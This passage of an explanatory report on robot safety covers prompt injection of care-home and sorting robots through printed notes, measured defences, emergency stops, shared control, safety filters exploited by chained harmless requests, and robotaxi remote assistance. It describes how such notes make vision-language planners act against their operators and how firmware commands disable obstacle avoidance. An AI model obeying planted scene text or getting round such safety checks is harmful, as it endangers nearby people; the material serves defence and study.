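The list itself also has to be safe. Robey and colleagues showed in 2024 that the Go2's model could switch off obstacle avoidance, and they shared their findings with Unitree before publishing. Antipov reports that two years later BT6 still found a command in the Go2's firmware that switched off obstacle avoidance, along with a skill named "attack_people()". The name doesn't prove what the skill does, but it is hard to think of a good reason to give a consumer robot a skill with that name.

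### Why authentication cannot settle it

Suppose the care-home robot authenticates its own camera, protects every image against alteration and rejects old ones. A picture of the note on the resident's chair still passes every check, because the camera did take it a moment ago. Authentication identifies only the device that delivered the words, not the person whose wishes they express.

Checks further along the chain don't help either. The planner is allowed to send walking commands, so when the note causes it to send one, the balance controller receives an authorised command from a legitimate program. Security engineers call a planner misused this way a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who has none. Authentication doesn't prevent harm from a jailbreak or a plainly harmful order either, because the user is the authorised worker.

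The care home could also authenticate the words by printing digitally signed codes and having the robot obey no others. This would suit a few fixed instructions, such as a marker for a room the robot mustn't enter. The signature would also have to cover the place and time, because an intruder could photograph a signed code and put a copy somewhere else. More importantly, most of the text a robot needs is unsigned, including door signs and medicine labels. The robot has to read this text as information, and the same model that processes it also selects the robot's actions.

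Recognising the operator's voice has similar limits. Surve and colleagues describe research in which attackers bypassed voice authentication with commands that people couldn't hear, or hid commands inside harmless-sounding speech. A request may also be worth acting on when it comes from a resident who isn't the operator. The robot should probably bring Mrs Jones water if she asks for it, but it shouldn't push her neighbour's wheelchair out of the way at her request.

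The argument is therefore right about what authentication proves, but authentication is still useful. A robot that takes orders only through the worker's authenticated headset, and treats everything it sees and hears as information, gives a stranger far less opportunity to control it than one that obeys whoever speaks to it. After an incident, authentication can also show that a particular worker's account sent the jailbreak, or that the worker's command was harmless and something in the image caused the trouble.

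### How well the defences work

Protection against these attacks is much less mature than protection of the radio link. Sabouri rates defences on the nine-point technology readiness scale, where 9 means proven in use. Defences for communication score 7 to 9, while those for perception and for the operator score only 3 to 5, so they are still largely experimental. Surve and colleagues found many documented attacks on the interface between people and robots, but few tested remedies.

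Samarakoon and colleagues measured three defences against their 20 notes. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check of the plan by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

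**Ranking the sources of instructions.** Telling the model to ignore text in the scene is a simple way to rank the operator above all other sources of instructions. This stopped nearly all the successful attacks on Gemini, but a quarter of those on GPT-4o still worked. When the command included the full sorting rule, two notes still worked on GPT-4o every time, one claiming that a basket was out of use and the other forbidding its use. Together they account for about half of the attacks that remained. An attacker who knew this would use one of these notes, and the defence would then be worthless under that command.

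A developer can also train a model to follow a ranking, rather than just describing it in the prompt. Robey and colleagues argue that this approach needs adapting for robots, because whether an order is harmful depends on the robot's surroundings. Even following the ranking perfectly wouldn't stop a robot from obeying a worker's harmful order unless the maker's safety rules ranked above the worker.

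**Checking the plan in a second request.** In the second defence, the same model received the image, the original command and the proposed plan in a separate request, and checked whether the plan followed the command. This stopped 85 per cent of the attacks that had succeeded on GPT-4o and 90 per cent on Gemini. But the image still contains the note, which can mislead the checker too. On Gemini, the remaining failures were concentrated among notes presented as being about safety or calibration. Giving the checker only the command and the plan might avoid this, but it couldn't then detect a resident in the way.

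Combining the two defences would help less than the table suggests. If they failed independently, about 1 per cent of the attacks on GPT-4o would get through both:

$$27.0\% \times \frac{6.7}{27.0} \times \frac{4.1}{27.0} \approx 1.0\%$$

A note that defeats one defence is probably more likely than the average note to defeat the other. On GPT-4o, both defences struggled with notes that claimed authority when the command spelled out the sorting rule. A checker that tests only whether the plan follows the user's command also does nothing to stop jailbreaking, because a jailbroken plan does follow the user's command.

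Software that found and covered all text in the image stopped every attack in 5,400 attempts, but it also stops the robot from reading. That doesn't matter when sorting fruit, but Samarakoon and colleagues warn that it could matter for medication labels. A care-home robot that hands out pills has to tell one resident's medicine from another's, so it could instead read labels with a separate program that returns only a name and a dose, and keep all other text from the planner. Covering text doesn't stop spoken instructions, and it works only if the software finds the text. The notes in this experiment were plainly printed and always in the same place.

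**Checking the plan against fixed rules.** Neither Samarakoon and colleagues nor Burbano and colleagues tested a program that compares each plan with rules that no wording can change, so there is no success rate to compare with those in the table. Their experiments suggest where it would work. A rule that obstacle avoidance must stay on while the robot is walking would have blocked the Go2's planned collision however the request was worded, because the rule applies to the function itself. A similar rule could have kept the G1's language model away from system commands.

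Fixed rules are weaker when the harmful action looks like an ordinary one. All three baskets in the sorting task were legitimate destinations, so a general rule would not have detected that an apple was going into the wrong one. Similarly, "walk forward one metre" is dangerous only if somebody is in the way, and a rule can detect that only by using the robot's sensors. The rule then becomes a safety filter on movement rather than a check on the plan. Such a filter may be the only option for a vision-language-action model that writes no plan.

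**Asking for confirmation.** None of these experiments measured how well human confirmation works. In principle, it is a good defense against prompt injection, because the worker can see that the robot is about to do something they never asked for. The request should reach the worker through the authenticated headset, since a spoken "yes" near the robot could come from anyone. It should also show the source of the instruction, as in "Walk to the chair because a note on it says so?", to give the worker a reason to check what they might quickly approve if asked only "Walk to the chair?"

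Confirmation is too slow for individual movements, since a robot moving at 1 m/s covers several metres while somebody reads a message. It suits rare decisions, such as entering a bedroom or lifting a person. If the robot requests confirmation too often, the worker will start agreeing without reading. Confirmation also does not protect against a worker who intends harm, because the same worker would confirm the action. A second person would have to approve the most dangerous actions, but a home with one carer on the night shift may have nobody else available.

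BT6 identified a kind of failure that also undermines confirmation. According to Antipov, earlier words or images can lead the robot to ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands. If the worker's "stop" passes through the same language model as the visitor's note, the note may already have changed how the model responds to "stop". The stop command therefore needs a path that bypasses the model.

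## Stopping a robot and taking back control

People must be able to stop a robot even if they have no right to give it any other order. A nurse who sees a care-home robot about to walk into a resident has no time to log in. But if anyone can stop the robot, an intruder can too, as the Raven II and Vision 60 cases showed.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Requiring a login keeps intruders from stopping the robot, but a forgotten password could leave it moving in an emergency. Whether a stop needs a login should therefore depend on how far the signal reaches. A button wired into the robot's body needs no login, because an intruder has to stand beside the robot to press it and can stop only that one. The wiring should bypass the AI model and the main computer, so that neither a note that misleads the model nor an intruder with root access can disable the button. A stop sent through the maker's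 cloud could halt thousands of robots at once, so it needs the same authentication as any other command. This doesn't delay the remote worker, because the headset is already logged in and can sign the stop automatically.

Some designs send the stop signal over a separate channel. Ding, Cui and colleagues built one at Siemens for a Unitree G1 moving small cubes along a conveyor (*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, 2026). If someone presses the emergency button or breaks a curtain of light beams, a safety-rated computer outside the robot sends a stop signal over industrial Wi-Fi. The protocol numbers its messages, checks that they arrive on time and adds a checksum. These measures detect faults but not forged messages, so the channel still needs authentication.

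After a stop, the robot stays still until a person clears the cause and confirms the restart on a control panel. If that confirmation also requires a login, an intruder can interrupt the robot's work but can't set it moving again. Many physical buttons offer a weaker version of this protection. According to ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button*, the user releases the company's button by twisting it, which prevents an accidental release, but anyone can twist it.

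### Why stopping can cause a fall

Engineers divide stops into three categories. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 leaves the power on after a controlled stop. Cutting the power is usually safe for a wheeled robot, but a robot that balances actively will collapse. The *Emergency Halt Procedure* in the Kangaroo documentation warns that an emergency stop makes the robot's legs go limp, and tells users to secure it to a crane or other support first. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop & Recovery* describes a robot dog whose joints resist movement instead, so it may sink to the ground.

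A care home has no crane. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, give the average humanoid's weight as 66 kg and its height as 163 cm, and the study warns that a falling one could trap a child or an elderly person. If its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases

$$E = mgh \approx 66 \times 9.8 \times 0.7 \approx 450\ \text{joules.}$$

This is twice the 225 joules that Sabouri calculates for a 50 kg robot dog running at 3 m/s. A person underneath wouldn't absorb all of it, but a stop that cuts a humanoid's power can be dangerous even when the robot is standing still.

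A moving robot also needs room to brake. Stopping that robot dog within a metre takes an average force of 225 newtons, a little under half its weight. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users to allow about the same distance on flat ground. Stopping within 20 cm would take 1,125 newtons, more than twice the robot's weight, and the robot would probably slip or tip over. Ding and colleagues point out that a humanoid with one foot in the air generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still.

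The outcome of a stop depends on its timing. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) recorded a G1 humanoid fetching an object from a conveyor, carrying it away and releasing it. They simulated a stop at thousands of moments in these recordings, and about 35 per cent of the stops ended in a fall or collision. Typically, the robot's legs stayed still while its arms hit something as they moved to a fixed stopping posture. The team trained a neural network to recognise in advance the moments when a stop would be unsafe. In five new runs, it identified 94.1 per cent of the unsafe moments but only 70.0 per cent of the safe ones, so a robot that relied on it would often stop unnecessarily.

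Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a controller for the G1 robot to choose between stopping upright and sinking to the ground with its joints damped. Its upright stops succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 simulated attempts, but were much less reliable at starting speeds of 2 to 3 m/s. On the real robot, it failed in 5 of 90 attempts across the three easiest movements and in 28 of 30 on the hardest.

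The system also sometimes chose the wrong response. In a separate simulated test, it approved 31 of the 797 upright stops that ended in failure and rejected 1,491 of the 15,364 that would have succeeded. An intruder who can trigger an open stop at a chosen moment may therefore be able to make a robot fall, as well as take it out of service.

### When the link fails

A robot that loses contact with its operator has four main options.

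| Response | Where it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Halt in a stable position | Work near people | The robot may block a doorway, and anyone who can jam the link can stop its work |
| Hold its position or grip | Supporting a person or a load | If it holds its last speed instead, it keeps walking |
| Return to a known place | Inspecting empty buildings | It travels unsupervised, and the route may have changed |
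| Carry on autonomously | Places where stopping is more dangerous, such as the middle of a road | Nobody can correct the software's mistakes |

An intruder can jam the link to trigger whatever response the maker has chosen for a lost connection. That response therefore has to be safe even when triggered deliberately, and the right choice may change during a task. For example, halting is appropriate while a robot walks towards a resident, but once it is lifting the resident, it should keep its grip.

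FME (2024), a Dutch technology industry association, says the rules for wireless controls require a machine to begin stopping automatically if it loses the connection for more than half a second. The stop may be a controlled one, and the machine must not restart just because the connection returns. A robot walking at 1 m/s can travel half a metre before it begins to stop. Sabouri estimates that a delay of 50 ms, a tenth of the limit, can make a robot dog miss a step on the stairs, so a legged robot needs its balance controller on board.

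An earlier version of Digit, the humanoid robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, had its safety controller outside the robot and fell if communication failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then put a safety computer on the robot and added a category 1 stop, which also works when the link fails. The company still keeps its deployed robots behind barriers.

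Ding and colleagues cut their G1's link 12 times, using four different methods. The robot reached a stable standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. A standard formula shows how far away a person needs to be for a stop to protect them:

$$S = K\,T + C$$

Here $S$ is the distance between the light curtain and the hazard, $K$ is the speed of an approaching person (1.6 m/s for someone walking), $T$ is the total stopping time, and $C$ allows for a hand or arm reaching through the curtain. Ding and colleagues estimate $T$ at about 1.1 seconds in the worst case, which gives a distance of nearly 1.8 metres before adding $C$. That exceeds the width of their 3 by 1.5 metre workspace. With the 1.3 seconds of their slowest link-loss trial, the distance would be 2.1 metres, and longer if the robot were walking towards the person.

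A robot handing a cup to a resident can't keep that distance. It needs a stop button, but it also has to move slowly and gently enough that a late stop doesn't cause serious injury.

### Who has priority

Suppose the remote worker steers the robot forwards while a nurse with a tablet steers it back, and the robot's software plans to turn left. Averaging the three commands could produce a movement that nobody wanted. The robot needs a fixed order of priority instead:

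1. **A stop from anyone.** The software may decide how to stop, for example by finishing a step, but not whether to.
2. **The safety software.** It may slow, change or block a movement to prevent a fall or collision, but it may not start a task.
3. **The operator who holds control.** Only one person holds it at a time. A second operator can stop the robot or ask for control, but the robot ignores their movement commands until they have it.
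4. **The robot's own plans.** The AI model acts only within a task that an operator has given it.

If two authorised people want control of the robot, the one beside it should normally be able to take over, because they can see the surroundings directly. A key switch on the robot's body would allow this even if an intruder had locked the operator out over the network, as was possible with the Vision 60. The home would have to guard the key, since whoever holds it can take control from the remote worker.

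The change of operator is itself a risky moment. A safe handover could follow these steps:

1. The new operator logs in and requests control, and the robot checks that they may have it now.
2. The robot comes to a stable stop, keeping hold of anything or anyone it is supporting.
3. The current operator releases control. If they don't respond, an authorised person at the robot can take it from them.
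4. The robot discards any waiting commands and agrees on a new key with the new operator's device, so old commands no longer work.
5. The new operator matches their posture to the robot's before their movements take effect.
6. The robot tells both operators who is in control and records the time.

The fifth step matters because a joint's motor pulls harder the further the joint is from its target. If the new operator's elbow is 60 degrees straighter than the robot's, the initial pull is 20 times as strong as for a 3-degree difference, unless the controller limits it. After control returns to the AI model, the model should wait for a new instruction or a confirmation, so that it doesn't resume an old task when the worker takes off the headset.

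### Safety filters and how they fail

A safety filter is a last software check that alters or blocks movements it judges dangerous, whoever commanded them. In one common type, the filter looks for the safe movement $u$ that is closest to the requested one, $u_{\text{ref}}$:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{\phi}(x,u) \le -\eta \ \text{ when } \phi(x) > 0$$

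The danger score $\phi$ depends on the robot's state $x$, including its distance from an obstacle and often its speed of approach. While the score is above zero, the filter accepts only movements that reduce it at a rate of at least $\eta$. When the score is zero or below, the robot carries out the original request.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Not an Accident* that the choice of $\eta$ can cause two opposite failures. If $\eta$ is too low, the robot may brake too gently. For example, an arm moving at 1 m/s and slowing by 5 m/s every second needs 10 cm to stop, so it will hit an obstacle 5 cm away even though the danger score is falling. If $\eta$ is too high, the filter may require more than the motors can deliver, so that no possible movement satisfies the rule. These filters also plan only the next movement, so they can steer the robot into a position with no safe way out.

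The researchers showed how an ordinary user could exploit this. A hospital visitor might ask a robot that is delivering medicine to fetch a glass of water on the way. Both tasks are safe on their own, but the detour can leave the robot's arm in a position or at a speed that causes a collision when the robot resumes the original task. The visitor doesn't need to hack anything, and every command comes from an authorised user.

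Bao and colleagues tested seven filters in simulation with a single obstacle and found a harmful combination of tasks for each. They then reproduced one failure per filter on a real G1, using only upper-body movements and stationary obstacles. For one of these cases, raising $\eta$ in simulation prevented the collision, but raising it further made the attack work again.

They also built a program to search for harmful detours, and gave it 125 simulated attempts in each scenario. It succeeded in 65.5 per cent of attempts, 1.86 times the 35.2 per cent rate for random choices, although the figure in the study's abstract is three times. Neither rate measures how common the problem is, because the researchers chose scenarios they already knew were vulnerable. They also assumed that the attacker knew the filter's settings, the robot's task and the position of every obstacle. The success of random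 choices is still worrying, because it suggests that an innocent request could cause the same collision in a vulnerable setting.

Bao and colleagues suggest that a robot should finish its scheduled tasks before starting a new one. This makes the robot less flexible, and a care home would need an exception for urgent requests. A filter that looks further ahead would be a lasting solution, but guaranteeing that it always finds a safe movement remains an open research problem. Like the Raven II's motion detector, the filter is safer on separate hardware, where an intruder with root access to the main computer can't easily switch it off.

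### What the standards require

The general standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, forbids an automatic restart and treats the emergency stop as a backup to other protection. It also requires a category 0 or 1 stop, so the power goes off either immediately or once the machine is still. This poorly suits a humanoid that needs power to stay standing. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's stop to category 1, but the power stays on, so it looks more like category 2.

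It is also hard to prove that a humanoid's stop is reliable. Ding and colleagues cite a conventional Siemens emergency stop with an estimated $7.35 \times 10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous use. It achieves this with switches that cut the power. Ding and colleagues couldn't calculate a failure rate for the humanoid because nobody has established how often its balance software fails. Prather and Keller add that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall even when nothing has broken.

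Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor's accuracy of over 99 per cent on unsafe moments satisfies level 2 of the four safety integrity levels that engineers use to grade protective systems. That claim isn't justified, because the figure comes from simulation, at a setting that also misjudged 38 per cent of safe moments, and because the levels depend on much more than a model's accuracy. Ding and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later wrote that such a monitor doesn't by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

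Existing robot standards leave gaps around machines that balance:

- **Industrial robots.** The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires a safety function for normal stops and limits the force of contact with people, as IBF Solutions explains. It doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, according to BSI, the British standards body.
- **Personal care robots.** ISO 13482 is the closest match for a care home. It tells makers to minimise instability, but Prather and Keller's study notes that it relies on stability tests for wheelchairs and doesn't address robots that balance actively.
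- **Self-balancing industrial robots.** ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was still a committee draft in June 2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. The draft excludes robots outside industrial workplaces, as well as those whose speed and direction only an operator controls. A care-home robot would therefore fall outside it.

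Cybersecurity requirements are less developed. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* reports that all the main frameworks now treat cybersecurity as a matter of physical safety, and that only China has a complete national standard for humanoids. The first claim seems too broad, since the public summary of ISO's draft for self-balancing robots doesn't mention cybersecurity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery applies from 20 January 2027, and its safety requirements cover stopping and "protection against corruption". Makers will have to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate changes, and machines will have to collect evidence of them. The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for military or police use, so it may not apply to robots such as the Vision 60.

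## Who is in control: levels of autonomy and shared control

When commands from people and software conflict, a fixed order of priority determines which one the robot follows. In ordinary work, though, a person and the software often jointly control a single movement. Engineers describe this division with autonomy levels, which are how much of a given task the robot's software determines on its own at a given time.

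### The main scales

Sheridan and Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater machines. It has ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
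| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a nurse has walked away from the screen, a robot at level 5 stays where it is, but a robot at level 6 starts moving once the time to veto runs out. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out.

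This scale mostly describes who chooses an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different degree. An alarm that detects a fallen resident and calls a nurse automates the first two almost completely and leaves the nurse to choose what to do. Parasuraman and colleagues urged more caution about automating risky decisions than information gathering, partly because people who rarely make a decision lose the skill and lose track of the situation.

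The car industry uses a different scale, J3016, from the engineering body SAE International. Its six levels depend on who performs the driving task and who takes over when the software can't.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Software does one, the person does the other | Person | Person |
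| 2 | Software | Person | Person |
| 3 | Software | Software | Person, when the software asks |
| 4 | Software, under set conditions | Software | Software |
| 5 | Software, wherever a person could drive | Software | Software |

The numbers on the two scales don't correspond. A robotaxi at SAE Level 4 needs nobody to approve its decisions, whereas a computer at Sheridan and Verplank's level 4 only makes recommendations.

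### One function at one time

People often speak of a "Level 4 car" or an "autonomous robot", but a level belongs to a particular function while it is running. J3016 itself assigns levels to driving features rather than to vehicles, because one car may have several features and the driver may switch between them during a trip. The care-home robot could change just as often in an afternoon:

| What the robot is doing | Who interprets the scene | Who chooses the action | Who controls the movement |
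|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing cups on its own | Software | Software | Software |
| Asking to enter a bedroom | Software | Software proposes, a nurse approves | Software |
| Handing over a drink by headset | Remote worker | Remote worker | Worker moves the arms, software places the feet |
| Taking a quick step to avoid falling | Software | Software | Software |

The situations in the last two rows can both occur within the same second. If the log recorded the robot as "in teleoperation" when the resident fell, it would be correct, but the software may still have chosen the step that knocked the resident over.

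The level of autonomy can also change for the same job over a few weeks. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, says its wheeled factory humanoid, AIR, starts every job under a human operator and learns from recordings until it can work alone, typically within a month. The operator then stays available for anything the robot hasn't encountered before. If the company's own timetable is right, two identical robots in one factory could be at different levels on the same job.

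### Why a level doesn't settle responsibility

J3016 describes its levels as technical rather than legal, so it does not support holding the person responsible at low levels and the manufacturer responsible at high ones. A level also records who was supposed to make a decision, which may differ from who was able to make it.

Suppose the care-home robot operates at level 6, announcing each step and giving a remote worker half a second to veto it. If messages take 250 ms each way and the worker needs about 200 ms to react, the veto reaches the robot about 700 ms after the announcement, when the step is already under way. In practice, the robot is operating at level 7. It would be unfair to blame the worker for not using the veto, and whoever chose the half-second limit bears more responsibility.

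Approval at level 5 can be just as meaningless if a nurse has stopped reading the requests. The nurse has formally decided, but the software chose the route and what to show. If the screen showed a resident in the way and the nurse approved anyway, the nurse's responsibility is much greater. Because the level is the same in both cases, an investigator has to ask what the person knew, how long they had to decide, and whether the robot would have obeyed them.

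### When two inputs make one movement

In shared control, the operator's input and the robot's software together determine a movement. One way to do this is to divide the body between them, as in Luo and colleagues' headset system, where the operator sets the hands and a planner moves the legs. Another way is to blend two commands for the same movement into a weighted average:

$$u = (1-a)\,h + a\,r$$

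Here $h$ is the person's input, $r$ is the software's, and $a$ is the weight given to the software, from 0 to 1. At $a=0$ the person has full control, and at $a=1$ the software does. The robot carries out the result, $u$.

Suppose the remote worker pushes the robot forwards at 0.2 m/s. The software has detected something near the robot's arm and wants to back away at 0.1 m/s, and its weight is 0.7:

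$$u = 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times (-0.1) = 0.06 - 0.07 = -0.01\ \text{m/s}$$

The robot backs up at a centimetre a second, a movement that neither the worker nor the software commanded. This is too slow to clear the obstacle quickly, and the worker, who is still pushing forwards, may mistake the movement for a fault and push harder.

The result is also sensitive to the weight $a$. At $a=0.6$ the robot moves forwards at 0.02 m/s, and it reverses when $a$ passes two thirds. Some designs raise $a$ when the software is more confident, so a slightly clearer camera image could reverse the robot's direction while the worker's hand stays still.

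If the robot backs into somebody, it helps to ask what would have happened without each input. If the worker had let go of the control ($h=0$), the robot would have moved backwards at 0.07 m/s, seven times its actual speed. Without the software, it would have moved forwards. The software therefore caused the harmful movement, and the worker's input slowed it.

That test doesn't always single out one party. Suppose a resident's footstool is straight ahead of the robot. The worker steers 30 degrees to the left of it at 0.2 m/s, the software steers 30 degrees to the right at the same speed, and the robot averages the two commands equally. The sideways parts cancel out, and the robot drives straight at the footstool at $0.2 \times \cos 30^\circ \approx 0.17$ m/s. Either command alone would have avoided the collision. The fault lies in the averaging rule, which was chosen by a designer who wasn't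 steering the robot.

An investigator can't recover the two inputs from the final movement, because infinitely many combinations of $h$, $r$ and $a$ give −0.01 m/s. The command record would have to store all three at every moment. Giving one party control at a time avoids the problem for walking commands, but a legged robot still needs some shared control because no operator can balance it by hand.

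### Advising a car and driving it

The clearest public evidence about how companies divide control comes from robotaxis and driverless trucks. J3016 separates two kinds of remote work. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice while the software keeps driving. In remote driving, which is a form of teleoperation, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. If the link fails during remote assistance, the software is still driving, but if it fails during remote driving, the car loses its driver and the software has to take over or stop the car.

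On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies. A day later, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some of the company's staff work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey published the companies' answers on 31 March with his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Markey is a critic of the industry, and the companies have a commercial interest in appearing autonomous. The report relies mainly on what the companies told him, so it is a better guide to their policies than to what happens on the road.

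Six of the seven companies wrote that their remote staff advise and never drive. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. In Motional's example, a remote worker might suggest two lane changes to a car stuck in a crowded pick-up area, and the software would decide whether and how to make them. May Mobility's staff can also approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour. This resembles Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, except that the software can still reject the manoeuvre after a person has approved it.

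| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Delay in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Suggest or approve paths | Nevada | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive | Texas, California | Not given |
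| Waymo | Advise, with one unused exception | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla was the exception. According to its letter, remote staff are authorised to take direct control when everything else has failed, for example to move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for somebody to reach it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less (another answer in the letter requires a standstill), and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Without taking direct control, they can nudge the car forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, restart its systems and change its destination.

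Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph (about 4.5 m/s), a car would travel 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla says it checks connection quality before accepting commands, but it gave no delay figures, and remote workers have crashed its robotaxis while driving them. While driving remotely, the worker is performing the driving task, even if the software was driving the same car at Level 4 a minute earlier.

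Waymo also has a narrow exception. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, specially trained staff in the US can prompt it to move forwards at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. The company doesn't count it as remote driving, but a person who decides when a car moves along a fixed path does more than give advice. A 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD supports Waymo's broader claim by confirming that the remote-assistance programme followed the industry's best practice.

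Restricting staff to advice also limits what an intruder can do. Somebody who steals a Waymo worker's account should be able to send only suggestions, which the car may refuse, while a stolen Tesla account might let the thief drive the car. Both companies require a hardware-based login, and Tesla says it authenticates and encrypts all commands. May Mobility says its system blocks expired and unauthorised commands. Aurora overstates its security when it says no outsider can remotely control its trucks on the road. Its design blocks one route of attack but doesn't rule out a break-in to the truck's own computer.

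### Whether the software can refuse bad advice

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo pointed to a video in which a car delays following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. But Markey's office describes a case in which a remote worker gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the incident.

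These two cases involve different kinds of error. The car could detect the cyclist with its own sensors, so it could check the advice. But a car usually asks for help because it can't interpret something, such as whether a bus is letting children off, so it can't reliably check the answer either. Letting the car refuse advice therefore protects well against a path that leads into an obstacle, but much less well against a wrong answer about what the scene means.

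The school-bus case also shows that knowing the SAE level helps little in assigning responsibility. The software was driving throughout, and receiving advice doesn't change the level. But a worker supplied the mistaken information, and Waymo designed the question, trained the worker and decided how much weight the answer should have.

Markey's office suggests that a slow connection or unfamiliarity with American road rules may have contributed, but offers no evidence for either. Half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, although the company trains them in local US rules and reserves its most complex tasks for a team in the US. No other company in the investigation uses overseas staff.

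The investigation overstates the importance of the extra delay from working overseas. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, and its two American centres, more than 1,000 miles apart, have equal delays. Markey's office replies that the overseas delay is two thirds longer. Both are right, but the difference is only 100 ms, and a complete answer takes seconds because a person has to look at the scene and think. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s covers half a metre in 100 ms and 15 metres in three seconds. The car therefore has to check its surroundings again before acting on any advice, wherever the adviser sits. In remote driving, however, an extra 100 ms matters throughout the manoeuvre.

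Tiredness could matter more than either. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility's staff work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. No federal standard covers these shifts or breaks.

### How often the cars need help

None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene. Motional came closest, writing that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now. The kind of help its cars need has changed, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

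Waymo's staffing figures don't reveal the rate either. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* describes them as monitoring the fleet, but Waymo says that they only answer requests and then return to a shared pool. The cars drove over 4 million miles a week, which gives

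$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000\ \text{miles}}{70 \times 168\ \text{hours}} \approx 340\ \text{miles per worker-hour.}$$

One person couldn't drive 43 cars at once, so these figures fit Waymo's account that the software does the driving. But the cars could still be getting frequent help. If each request took 30 seconds, a fully occupied worker could answer 120 an hour, or one for every three miles driven. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't tell from the number of staff.

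Waymo argues that publishing the number of requests would be misleading because its cars resolve the vast majority themselves before anyone replies. It also calls the figures trade secrets. The first argument is a good reason to publish the number of answers that changed a car's plan alongside the number of requests, but not to withhold both.

An average would also not show what happens when many cars need help at once. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, a surge of requests overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff and robotaxis sat motionless at junctions. If 700 cars sent a request at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 workers would need ten rounds to answer them all, and the last cars would wait about five minutes. A stationary car is usually safer than one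 that proceeds without an answer, but it may block an ambulance. Tesla used the blackout to argue for its own model, though Thubron adds that Tesla's service also relied on human drivers inside the cars.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and promised a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Laws already differ on whether a remote worker counts as a driver. Remote staff are likely to remain. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told The News International that people will influence how these vehicles behave, and therefore their safety, for the foreseeable future.

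### Home robots with remote workers

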